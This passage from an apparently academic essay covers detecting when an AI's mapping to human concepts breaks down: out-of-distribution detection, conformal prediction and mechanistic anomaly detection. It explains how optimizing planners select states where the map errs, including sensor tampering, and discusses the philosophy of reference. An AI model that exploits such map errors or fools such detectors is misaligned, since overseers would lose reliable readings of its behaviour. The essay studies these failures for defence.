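A map may have stopped working if the state is unlike those used to build the map, if its readings violate a human-level law, or if another local map gives a different reading. The gluing error described earlier is one way to score this disagreement. The table illustrates each sign, mainly with the patient example, where the law is M = L, map 1 takes L from the heartbeat, and map 2 takes L from brain function.

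| Sign | A case it catches | A case it misses | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar state | The first ventilated patient without brain function, if map 1 comes from records made before ventilators | The third such patient, if the records already contain two | A ventilated patient whose brain still functions |
| Broken law | Map 1 for a ventilated patient without brain function (L = 1, M = 0) | The joined map for the same patient (L = 0, M = 0), although wounds still heal | A conscious patient with an incurable illness, who is alive but cannot recover |
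| Disagreeing maps | The same patient under map 1 (L = 1) and map 2 (L = 0) | The same patient under a heartbeat map and a pulse map (both L = 1) | A Celsius map and a Fahrenheit map of the same temperature |

Unfamiliarity measures distance from past data, so it can't reveal a mistake the map was already making on that data. When a law is broken, the law itself may be wrong. The patient with the incurable illness is technically outside the region, because the law defines it, but the reading "alive" is correct. Disagreement between maps doesn't show which one is wrong. Map 2 is still valid for the ventilated patient without brain function, so an agent that discards both readings loses a good one. All three signs can also be absent when familiar concepts break down in a new world model, which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls model splintering.

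### A benchmark with known answers

Researchers can also look for a map's failures by experiment before anyone uses it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) investigated which experiments would detect a failure. The researchers built ten simulated systems, each with a high-level description known to be correct. One is a gas of particles, which the ideal gas law describes. Others include a population of predators and prey, a gene network, an adding circuit, the 6502 processor, and a small neural network compiled from a program that ranks numbers. They then made wrong versions by changing the detailed model, the high-level description or the map, or by moving the system into conditions where the description no longer holds.

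They applied over thirty metrics to the correct and incorrect versions. Observational metrics compare the outputs of the two models, and functional metrics compare how their outputs change with the inputs. Information-theoretic metrics compare what the internal states encode. Causal metrics compare the results of intervening on both models. A good metric should give a correct description an error of at most 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a wrong description an error of at least 0.15. Only metrics based on causal abstraction reliably separated correct descriptions from wrong ones.

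Méloux and colleagues also introduced a metric of their own, the causal abstraction error. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{CAE}=\mathbb{E}_{i,u}\Big[D\big(C_{\omega(i)}(\delta(u)),\;\tau(F_i(u))\big)\Big]$$

where *D* measures the difference between the human model's prediction and the map's reading, and the average runs over randomly drawn interventions *i* and starting conditions *u*. Earlier work had averaged abstraction errors in this way. What is new is that some of the interventions perturb unmapped variables. A map that ignores a variable implies that it doesn't matter, so ω translates a change in that variable into no intervention at all. If the readings change anyway, the error rises.

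### The failures that only this perturbation reveals

Méloux and colleagues tested the metrics on six wrong descriptions that either match the system in passive data or fail only under particular interventions. The last three columns show which causal metrics detected each one.

| Failure | What happens in the system | Wrong description | Interchange intervention accuracy | CAE without unmapped variables | Full CAE |
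|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | An unmapped resource changes the final number of prey | Only the initial populations matter | no | no | yes |
| Backup path | *y* = 1 if *m* = 1 or exactly one of *a* and *b* is 1 | *y* = *m* | no | no | yes |
| Wrong intermediate variable | *m* = 2*x*, *z* = *m* + 3 | *m* = 3*x*, *z* = ⅔*m* + 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Spurious mediator | *m* = 2*x* + 1, *y* = 3*x* + 2 | *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
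| Unreachable states | *m* is only ever 0 or 2, and the output is 1 if *m* ≥ 2 | The output is 1 if *m* ≥ 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Wrong causal direction | *m* = 2*x* + 1, *y* = 1.5*m* + 0.5 | *y* = 3*x* + 2, whatever *m* is | no | yes | yes |

In the backup-path case, *a* and *b* are unmapped. While both are 0, *y* always equals *m*, so a researcher can set *x* and *m* as often as they like without finding a mismatch. Setting *a* to 1 opens the backup path, and *y* is then 1 even if *m* is 0. Setting *b* to 1 as well closes it again, so the researcher has to vary *a* and *b* independently. If *m*, *a* and *b* are random, the wrong description fails in a quarter of trials.

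Map 1 has the same kind of flaw, because the unmapped ventilator provides a second route to a heartbeat.

The perturbations can also make a correct description look worse, because they may push a system into states it would never reach by itself. This made the full metric slower to detect the unreachable-states failure. The metric tests only the variables the modeller lists as unmapped. Most of the ten systems had none, because the researchers classed the remaining details, such as the positions of the gas particles, as internal. The evidence for this step therefore comes mainly from the first two controlled failures. The metric also does not rule out maps that pass only because they are complicated enough to fit anything.

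### How many trials a rare failure takes

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a wrong description from a correct one. Rare failures take longer to find. If a map fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the probability that *n* independent trials all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, one needs

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{p}$$

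That is 29 trials for *p* = 0.1 and about 3,000 for *p* = 0.001. Méloux and colleagues confirmed the pattern on compiled networks that rank between 2 and 15 numbers. Their wrong description ranked the first number highest whenever it was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ random lists of ℓ numbers on average. The number of interventions they needed grew in proportion to ℓ.

Choosing the right cases can avoid most of this testing. If map 1 fails for 2 of the 1,000 patients in a ward, random testing takes about 1,500 trials. If only 20 patients are on ventilators and both failures are among them, testing only ventilated patients takes 29. But a researcher would do this only if they already suspected that ventilators mattered.

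### Where the gas laws stop working

Researchers can also use the causal abstraction error to find where a map stops holding, because the error is a number. Méloux and colleagues simulated 128 gas particles and compared two high-level laws, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and mutual attraction. In a thin gas at moderate temperature (density 0.05 and temperature 3.4, in the simulation's units), the error in predicting pressure was 0.023 for the ideal gas law and 0.014 for the van der Waals equation.

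As density rose, the ideal gas law's error climbed steadily, while the van der Waals equation's error stayed below 0.05 over a much wider range. Above a density of 0.45, both errors were close to 1. Both laws also failed at temperatures below 1, where the particles cluster and errors were around 0.8, but worked well above 4. Each measurement used only ten samples, so these boundaries are approximate. They are still useful because a user can check the density and temperature directly instead of waiting for a warning sign.

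### Out-of-distribution detection

Once a map is in use, a detector has to judge each new state, usually without knowing the correct reading. Out-of-distribution detection does this by comparing the state with the training data. Many such detectors use a neural network that sorts inputs into classes. One common type computes the distance

$$d(x)=\min_c\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

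where *e*(*x*) is the network's internal representation of the input, μ<sub>c</sub> is the average representation of class *c*, and Σ describes how widely representations spread in each direction. A large distance triggers an alarm. Another type triggers an alarm when the network isn't confident about which class the input belongs to.

Researchers usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random outside input gets a higher alarm score than a random inside one. A useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

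Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method had an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it represented them similarly. The confidence method can also fail, because a network may classify a dog as a cat with high confidence but have low confidence on a blurry picture of a real cat. A detector attached to an AI's world model would likewise miss any difference that the AI has not learned to represent.

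Training a detector on examples of outside inputs helps less than it seems to. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear detector to the internal representations of image networks, using several datasets of outside images. They tested it on new images from those datasets and on a dataset left out of the fitting. The table gives the average AUROC over 11 networks for ImageNet and 6 for CIFAR-100, two standard image collections.

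| | Detector with no fitting | Fitted, familiar kind of outside image | Fitted, unseen kind of outside image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on unseen kinds of image than a simple score that used no outside images. It had mostly learned to recognize particular datasets. Detecting new kinds of state outside a map's validity region is like this test on unseen kinds of image.

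Subtle differences remain the hardest to detect. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a detector that improved greatly on images very different from the training data, especially textures, consistently lost accuracy on one set of images that closely resembled it. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors for agents that learn by trial and error. Even the best detectors raised many false alarms when the threshold was low enough to catch 95% of the hard anomalies.

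### What detection cannot guarantee

Some of these limits are mathematical. If a detector receives only heart monitor data, ventilated patients with and without brain function can look identical, and any rule will then classify them the same way. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection is impossible in general when inputs from inside and outside the validity region overlap like this.

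Even when inside and outside states don't overlap, examples from inside the region can't guarantee that a detector will work. Unless the detector flags every state, it accepts some, and the examples can't rule out that outside states are among them. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about outside states, for instance that they keep a minimum distance from the inside ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves impossibility theorems for several settings and gives conditions under which a detector can learn the task.

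### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a map estimates patients' blood pressure, and a hospital measures the map's error on 99 patients, sorts the errors, and takes the 90th smallest, say 8 units. For the next patient, the method reports the map's estimate plus or minus 8. If the new patient is just like the others, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This probability is the same however inaccurate the map is, but an inaccurate map gives wide intervals.

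The same ranking can serve as an alarm. If the hospital scores how unusual each patient is and flags a new one only if they score higher than all 99, the false alarm rate is at most 1%. There is no similar guarantee on how many states outside the region the alarm will catch.

Both guarantees assume exchangeability, which *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) defines as the requirement that reordering the cases, including the new one, leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. This assumption fails when the new patient comes from a different kind of ward.

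*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) applies conformal prediction to classifiers that may decline to answer. In a version that breaks ties at random, the error rate exactly equals the chosen rate. That rate is an average over patients, so the method can still be wrong about every patient in a small group. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions about the data, conformal prediction cannot give a useful guarantee for each particular input.

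### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The methods so far test whether an input looks unusual or estimate how wrong a prediction may be. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed checking whether a model reaches its output for the usual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault and an AI that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. (ELK, short for eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) In the training data, the cameras show the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief replaces it with a fake, the AI still predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, but for a different reason.

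The plan is to explain, in terms of the network's internals, why its predictions show the diamond on trusted data, and then to check how much of the output on each new input that explanation accounts for. The check should flag any input that the model handles in a new way, even an ordinary one, but not a strange input that it handles in the normal way.

This fits the patient example well. A heartbeat is usually caused by brain function, and a ventilator is a new cause. But a new cause doesn't always make the heartbeat a misleading sign of life. A pacemaker is also a new cause, and a person who has one is plainly alive.

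So far the method provides no guarantees. It still needs a precise definition of an explanation and of when one applies to a new case. A researcher at ARC later reported that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC had mostly deprioritized it.

Simple detectors have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions with the first group of names, then had to recognize when a model was using the faulty rule on hard questions with names they hadn't seen.

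On the five arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97. On the other five, it was between 0.49 and 0.91 for Mistral 7B and between 0.42 and 0.53 for Llama 3.1 8B. On three of those five tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently in the test, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, but the averages were still only 0.49 and 0.53. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

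### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if outside states are rare. Suppose 1 state in 10,000 lies outside the region, and a detector flags 99% of those states and 1% of the rest. Out of a million states:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Inside | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1 in 100. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be right.

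Such a detector may still be worth having. When it raises no alarm, the chance that the state is outside the region is only about one in a million, so a hospital that could have a doctor check the roughly 1% of cases it flags would miss very little. But if only one in a hundred alarms turns out to be a real problem, people may stop taking them seriously.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about half if its false alarms were independent of the first one's, but that is a strong assumption. Johnston and colleagues found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the performance of different detectors that used the models' activations, which suggests they mostly draw the same distinctions. Simply combining these detectors with a less similar type did not help.

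### How planning seeks out errors

All of these rates describe states that arise without a planner choosing them. A planner that maximizes a transferred value, such as the agent that would ventilate everyone to keep L = 1, chooses its states and favours those whose value the map overestimates. If the map's estimate of a plan's value is the true value plus an error, a plan can rank first because its true value is high or because its error is large and positive.

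Suppose every plan has a true value between 0 and 10. The map rates nearly all of them correctly but gives 1 in 10,000 a rating of 20. A planner that picks the highest-rated plan will choose an overrated plan whenever it finds one. The last column is for a planner with a detector that blocks 99% of the overrated plans.

| Plans the planner considers | Chance of choosing an overrated plan | With the detector |
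|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The map is equally accurate in every row, and only the amount of search changes. Blocking 99% of the overrated plans lets the planner consider about 100 times as many plans at the same risk, but a more powerful planner can cancel that benefit by searching more. The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the detector misses plans at random. If the detector tends to miss the kind of plan that the planner favours, it helps less.

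Errors in the other direction are less dangerous. If the map rates a good plan too low, the planner passes it over, but it doesn't search for other plans the map underrates.

Small errors everywhere have a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the map's errors in rating them follow a bell curve centered on zero. The plan the map rates highest will then look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is.

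ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives an example from number theory. Fermat's test for whether *n* is prime checks that *a<sup>n</sup>* leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*, for some smaller number *a*. Every prime passes for every *a*, but a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, do too. Below a million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes for every *a* is almost certainly prime.

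Now suppose someone uses the test to search for a large prime that ends in 5. No such prime exists, because every number that ends in 5 is divisible by 5. The search will still find numbers that pass the test, such as the Carmichael number 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17). Every pass in this search is an error, although the test was previously wrong only about once in 1,800 passes. ARC argues that this can happen whenever the extra requirement is rare among the real cases and common among the false ones. Similarly, an AI that looks for plans after which sensors show happy people may find plans that tamper with the sensors, if those are easier to find than plans that make people happy.

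A number theorist can use better tests to tell primes from Carmichael numbers, but it is an open question whether an AI's overseers always have a better test available. The ARC post gives a probability of about 20% that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. It also reports that ARC knows of no clear counterexample.

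Error rates measured on ordinary states therefore don't apply to the states a planner selects. Three thousand trials without a failure are good evidence that a map fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 states of the kind tested, but a planner may select only states where the map fails. The conformal guarantee also no longer holds, because states selected for their high readings are not exchangeable with unselected states.

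A better method is to measure the map's error on the states the planner actually picks, using another way to determine the truth about them. But correcting the map changes which states the planner picks, and giving the planner more time lets it search further. Each measurement therefore holds only for one map, one planner and one amount of search.

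## What a transferred value implies about states that no map covers

Suppose a detector correctly reports that a state lies outside every map's validity region. The agent still has values for all the covered states, but those values alone imply nothing about the new one.

Let *R* be the part of the AI's state space that the maps cover, and let *v*(*s*) = *U*(τ(*s*)) be the transferred value there. An extension of *v* assigns a value to every uncovered state and keeps all the values inside *R*. For any uncovered state *s*<sub>0</sub> and any number *r*, one extension gives *s*<sub>0</sub> the value *r* and every other uncovered state the value 0. The values on *R* therefore don't constrain the value at *s*<sub>0</sub>. Extending the maps to more states doesn't help unless *s*<sub>0</sub> is one of them. The same argument applies to a concept such as "alive", which an extension can set to 1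 or 0 at any uncovered state.

Any conclusion about *s*<sub>0</sub> therefore needs a restriction on which extensions count.

### Permitted extensions and warranted claims

An extension is permitted if it satisfies the restrictions someone has adopted. A claim is warranted if there is at least one permitted extension and the claim is true on all of them. If a permitted extension didn't have to exist, restrictions that contradict the covered values would make every claim warranted. The three maps of the turning rod have no permitted extension, because no function agrees with all of them.

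Each added restriction shrinks the set of permitted extensions and so can only add warranted claims, as long as the set doesn't become empty. Someone who doubts a restriction can drop it, which may remove some warranted claims but never adds new ones.

The definition adapts supervaluation, a method for handling vague language. According to *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975), a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on all ways of making it completely precise. Fine invents a word, "nice", that applies to a number if it is greater than 15 and does not apply if it is less than 13. The rule leaves out 13, 14 and 15, much as a local map leaves out some states. "14 is nice" is true on some ways of completing the rule and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. "14 is nice or 14 is not nice" is true on all of them, so it is true.

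Fine objects to the seemingly simpler option of giving undecided sentences a third truth value, "indefinite". His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, but "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Each sentence joins two indefinite parts, so no rule based only on the truth values of the parts can give both results. Fine calls logical links between undecided sentences, such as the incompatibility of "pink" and "red" here, penumbral connections.

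Utilities have similar links, so ranking two options can be justified even when their ranges overlap. The two treatments in the earlier example had overlapping ranges, but if both are equally likely to cause pain, the one that adds more years is better no matter how bad the pain is.

Supervaluation is controversial as a theory of truth. *Vague, So Untrue* accepts classical logic for vague language but rejects the step from "true on every precise version" to "true", and holds that vague sentences are untrue. Fine later proposed a different approach. Warrant doesn't depend on this dispute, because it requires only that a claim hold on every permitted extension. But it shares an awkward feature with supervaluation, since "One of these two options is at least as good as the other" can be warranted when there is no warrant for calling either one better.

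### Options that are partly covered

Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 100, and that an agent knows how likely each of three options is to lead to a covered state. If an option does so with probability *p* and has mean utility *m* when it does, its expected utility satisfies

$$pm\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[V]\;\le\;pm+100(1-p)$$

| Option | Chance of a covered state | Mean utility there | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
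|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 60 | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| B | 70% | 80 | 56 | 86 |
| C | 99% | 50 | 49.5 | 50.5 |

A ranks above C on every permitted extension, because A's lowest value is higher than C's highest. B also ranks above C, although B is the least covered option and C is the most covered.

These bounds do not settle A against B. If A's uncovered states have a mean value of *a* and B's have a mean value of *b*, then

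$$\mathbb{E}[V_A]-\mathbb{E}[V_B]=2.8+0.02a-0.3b$$

Whatever *a* is, B is better if *b* is above 16, and A is better if *b* is below about 9.3. Both conditional claims are warranted, so the agent mainly needs to learn about B's uncovered states.

A's advantage over C is fairly robust. A detector may misjudge how often an option stays inside the covered region, but A would still beat C if it stayed inside only 85% of the time, which would make its lowest value 51. A would also beat C if uncovered states could be worse than 0, provided none was worth less than −415. B's advantage over C is more fragile and disappears if uncovered states can be worth less than about −18. If utility had no limits, C could beat either A or B.

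### What could justify a restriction

Assuming that every state's value lies between 0 and 100 is itself a restriction, and it is easy to make this assumption by accident. We can choose a scale on which the worst covered state is worth 0 and the best is worth 100, but an uncovered state could still be worth far less than 0.

A floor is a claim about what a person would choose. On this scale, a floor of −415 means that the person would rather take a gamble with a 19% chance of any uncovered state and an 81% chance of the best covered state than get the worst covered state for certain. People can consider such a gamble only if someone can describe the uncovered state to them. A designer could instead cap the agent's utility function at both ends, but the cap would describe the agent's objective and might not match the person's values.

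Another restriction limits how fast value can change. Suppose *d*(*s*, *r*) is the distance between two states and value changes by at most *K* per unit of distance. Then every covered state *r* limits the value of an uncovered state *s*:

$$\max_{r\in R}\big[v(r)-K\,d(s,r)\big]\;\le\;V(s)\;\le\;\min_{r\in R}\big[v(r)+K\,d(s,r)\big]$$

For example, let *K* be 4. A covered state with value 60 at distance 5 from *s* puts *V*(*s*) between 40 and 80, and one with value 30 at distance 8 puts it between −2 and 62. Together they put *V*(*s*) between 40 and 62.

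The data can show that a proposed *K* is too small if two covered states differ in value by more than it allows, but they cannot show that it is large enough, because value may change faster outside *R*. The limit also depends on the distance measure, which changes when even a single variable is rescaled. Human values also often jump at the boundary of a concept. For example, signing a contract barely changes it physically but can greatly change its value.

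Monotonicity is the assumption that a state with at least as much of every good thing as another is worth at least as much. Under this assumption, a covered state's value is a lower bound on the value of any uncovered state that improves on it in every respect. The agent can use this bound only if it can still tell how much of each good thing an uncovered state contains, so part of the map must still work outside the covered region. The assumption can also be wrong. For example, more visits from a relative would make things worse for a patient who dreads them.

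Either restriction could settle the choice between A and B, when added to the limits of 0 and 100:

| What the agent assumes about B's uncovered states | B's expected utility | Comparison with A |
|---|---|---|
| Only that each is worth between 0 and 100 | 56 to 86 | unsettled |
| Each is within distance 5 of a covered state worth 80, and *K* = 4 | 74 to 86 | B is better |
| Each is at least as good in every respect as a covered state worth 20 | 62 to 86 | B is better |

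### The preserved patient

Suppose doctors learn to preserve a body after the heart and brain have stopped, so that they can revive the person later. The AI's model needs a new variable N for preservation, and its equation for recovery becomes P = (B and H) or N. A preserved patient has no brain function or heartbeat (B = H = 0) but can recover (P = 1).

Map 1, map 2 and the joined map all give the patient the values "not alive" (L = 0) and "recovery possible" (M = 1). These values violate the human's law M = L, so the patient is outside every validity region, even though the maps agree completely.

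Before preservation existed, the joined map's formula, L = B and H, always gave the same result as L = P. The two formulas agree on every covered state and disagree about the preserved patient. There are at least three ways to complete the human concepts:

| Description of the preserved patient | L | M | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive, because revival is possible | 1 | 1 | reading L from heartbeat and brain function |
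| Dead, although recovery is possible | 0 | 1 | the law M = L |
| Dead, because revival from this condition doesn't count as recovery | 0 | 0 | reading M from P |

If all three descriptions are permitted, one warranted claim is that the patient is not both alive and beyond recovery. Requiring the law M = L rules out the second description. "The patient is alive if and only if recovery is possible" is then warranted, though neither "the patient is alive" nor "recovery is possible" is warranted by itself. This is a penumbral connection like the one between pink and red. Requiring M = P as well leaves only the first description, on which the patient is alive. But the law M = L is open to doubt, since it already gave the wrong result for a conscious patient with an incurable illness.

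Now suppose a living patient is worth 80 and a dead one 0. If more brain function, heartbeat or chance of recovery never makes things worse, the preserved patient is worth at least as much as a dead one and no more than a living one, so between 0 and 80. Keeping the body preserved is then at least as good as destroying it, if it costs nothing. If it costs 5 points elsewhere, the restriction does not settle the matter. (Someone who thinks that waking in a distant future would be a misfortune would reject the restriction itself.)

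The range implied by a limit on the rate of change depends on how distance is measured. Let the distance between two patients be the number of variables among B, H and P on which they differ. The lowest limit that fits the joined map's readings is 40 points per variable, which puts the preserved patient between 0 and 40. If the distance also counts N, the same limit gives a range from −40 to 80.

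### Values as undefined outside the person's model

Whether there is a fact about the preserved patient that could narrow these ranges further is a matter of dispute. The most direct argument that there is none starts from the account of value behind Wentworth's pointers problem:

1. A person's utility is a function of the variables in that person's world model.
2. No state of the person's model corresponds to the preserved patient, because the model contains the law M = L.
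3. A function has no value at an input outside its domain.
4. So the preserved patient has no value for that person, and there is nothing to discover.

The second premise is open to challenge. An intervention that sets M to 1 suspends the law, so the model can represent someone who is dead but could recover. A person's utility function, written as a table over L and M, might therefore have an entry for that combination. But if the person never expected to meet such a case, the entry never influenced their choices, so any number there would fit their behaviour equally well.

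A more serious objection is that people learn. They expect to be wrong about the world, and they still care about things when their models change. A family that learns about preservation would hardly conclude that it no longer cared about the patient. On this view, an account of someone's values should include how they would want to revise their concepts.

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that the family forms a new value when it learns the new facts. Two people with the same original model and utility function might revise them differently, so the originals did not determine the answer. This reply is weaker if people already have settled views about how to revise, since those views are part of their present values. The first premise is then false, because a view about how to change a model is not a function of the variables in that model.

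### Open texture

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most empirical concepts have gaps that nobody has noticed. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes one of his examples. Someone finds a cat next door, but the creature later grows gigantic, or people find that they can revive it after death. Waismann asks whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. The paper defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies.

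In *Open Texture*, Margalit reconstructs Waismann's argument that no set of rules can determine how a word applies in every possible situation, because nobody can envisage them all. Waismann distinguishes this open texture from vagueness, which people can remedy with more accurate rules. For example, they could make "tall" precise by agreeing that it applies to men of at least 1.835 metres. The word would still have open texture, because nobody knows what the next unforeseen case will involve.

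Shapiro and Roberts add that open texture often shows when something speakers took for granted turns out to be false. People once assumed that the woman who produces the egg also carries the child. When medicine made it possible for these to be two different women, it was unsettled which one the word "mother" applied to. The law M = L is a similar assumption, and preservation would break it. On this view, people could decide that preserved patients are alive, or invent a new word for them, but they could not discover that the old word had already covered them.

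The argument may rest on a confusion between what people can foresee and what is the case. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture* objects that Waismann does not properly separate semantic points from epistemic ones. The premise that nobody can envisage every situation is about knowledge, but the conclusion is that nothing determines how the word applies. A simple rule such as "heavier than one kilogram" can settle cases that nobody has thought of.

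A supporter can drop the premise about foresight and argue from how speakers use words. Speakers who learned "cat" from ordinary cats have never used the word in a way that distinguishes a meaning that includes revivable cats from one that excludes them. This applies the basic result about extensions to words. The argument then depends on whether anything besides use could determine which meaning the word has.

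Open texture also limits supervaluation. Fine distinguishes words that have borderline cases from words that merely could have them, and says that this is roughly Waismann's distinction, so the method applies to both. One can list the possible descriptions of the preserved patient and check a claim against each, but nobody can make such a list for a case that nobody has imagined. A general restriction, such as a floor on utility, can still cover that case, but only if it holds for states that nobody has examined.

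### Partial denotation

Hartry Field is more specific, because he identifies what a word might refer to. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1973 that the word "mass", as Newtonian physicists used it, partially referred to two quantities rather than determinately referring to one.

Newtonian physicists believed that momentum equals mass times velocity and that an object's mass doesn't depend on who measures it. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Relativistic mass gives the right momentum but depends on the observer, while rest mass is the same for all observers but gives the wrong momentum at high speed. At 300 metres per second, the two quantities differ by less than one part in a trillion. At 60% of the speed of light, an object with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

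Field argues from two premises: each candidate satisfies some of the central beliefs speakers held about mass, and no fact about those speakers makes one candidate the right one. A sentence about mass is then true if it is true for both candidates and false if it is false for both. The test for a warranted claim has the same form. "Alive" may partially refer to having a heartbeat and brain function and partially to being able to recover, in which case "The preserved patient is alive" would be neither true nor false.

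Field gives a clearer example from mathematics in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. The number −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*, and exchanging them leaves every law of arithmetic unchanged. If another community has its own symbol for one of them, nothing in its mathematics favours translating the symbol as *i* rather than −*i*. According to Field, there is no fact about which translation is correct, so this is not a limit on knowledge. The case of the preserved patient is less clear-cut, because the two candidates for "alive" are not interchangeable in this way, and some difference between them might favour one.

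Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that imprecise definitions do not normally make reference indeterminate. It may be unclear which beliefs about a thing belong to its definition, but this is harmless if every version picks out the same thing. For example, as long as heartbeat, brain function and the possibility of recovery occurred together, it made no practical difference which of them defined "alive".

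The objection is correct about the covered states, but it does not help with the case of the preserved patient, where the possible definitions give different results. Someone can therefore accept Papineau's conclusion for normal cases and Field's for this one.

### Externalism about reference

Externalists answer that the world, and not only use and belief, can determine how a word applies. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam concluded that the word still referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

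Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, gives a similar account of gold, which comes down to three premises:

1. Speakers use "gold" for the kind of substance that almost all of certain samples belong to.
2. Almost all of the samples do belong to one kind.
3. Whether something else belongs to that kind depends on its nature, not on the tests that speakers happen to know.

It follows that "gold" already applied, or failed to apply, to pieces of metal that nobody had examined. Iron pyrites was never gold, even if it fooled people. If gold were really blue and only looked yellow because of an optical illusion, people who discovered the illusion would learn that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. Scientists discovered that gold is the element with atomic number 79, and on Kripke's view this corrected people's beliefs without changing what the word meant.

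If "alive" works in the same way, the preserved patient is already either alive or not alive. Only one extension of the concept is correct, and the others remain permitted because nobody knows which is correct. An agent should then treat the question as one for research. If Waismann or Field is right, researchers can describe the patient's body in more detail but cannot find out whether "alive" applies.

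Externalism is widely accepted. The New Statesman (2025) quotes one philosopher as saying, "We're all externalists now." But the standard examples of externalism are substances and species, and the second premise is less secure for "alive". Kripke allows that if the samples do not belong to one kind, "reactions can vary". People may say there are two kinds of gold, or stop using the word. Jade is a real case, because the name covers two minerals. The samples for "alive" would be the living people around us, who have heartbeats, brain function and, for the most part, the ability to recover. Several kinds fit these samples equally well.

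An externalist can reply that the right kind is the one that explains the rest. The structure of H<sub>2</sub>O explains why water boils and freezes as it does, while the look of water explains very little. But which similarities matter depends partly on people's purposes, as Putnam accepted. Shapiro and Roberts point out that cooks classify tomatoes with lettuce and biologists classify them with oranges. They add that there may be no clear way to tell which words are supposed to name natural kinds. For "alive", a biologist might choose the body's ability to maintain itself, while a family might care most whether the patient will wake up.

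Putnam later raised doubts of his own. In *Comment on Fodor's "Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem"* (1982), he held that whether to treat "water" on Twin Earth as the same word as ours depends on why one is translating it. The Routledge Encyclopedia also describes a later argument of Putnam's that reference is indeterminate because any theory has unintended models, interpretations that make all its sentences true but assign the wrong things to its words. This resembles the basic result about extensions, applied to a whole language. An externalist will answer that causal contact with samples, rather than the truth of a theory, fixes what words refer to. That answer works best where there has been contact, and nobody has yet had contact with a preserved patient.

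Causal contact can also give a word a referent when it should have none. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao discusses the objection that causal theories cannot explain why some words fail to refer. Suppose people use "ghost" for whatever causes the noises in an old house, and the cause is the plumbing. A purely causal theory would make "ghost" refer to the pipes, so a wish for ghosts to be happy would be a wish about pipes. Hybrid theories avoid this by also requiring the cause to fit a description.

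Hao argues that a causal description can remain exactly true when theories change if it includes the relevant experimental conditions and contexts. Such a description is much like a local map with a stated validity region. Restricting it to those conditions keeps it true but also limits what it can establish about cases outside them.

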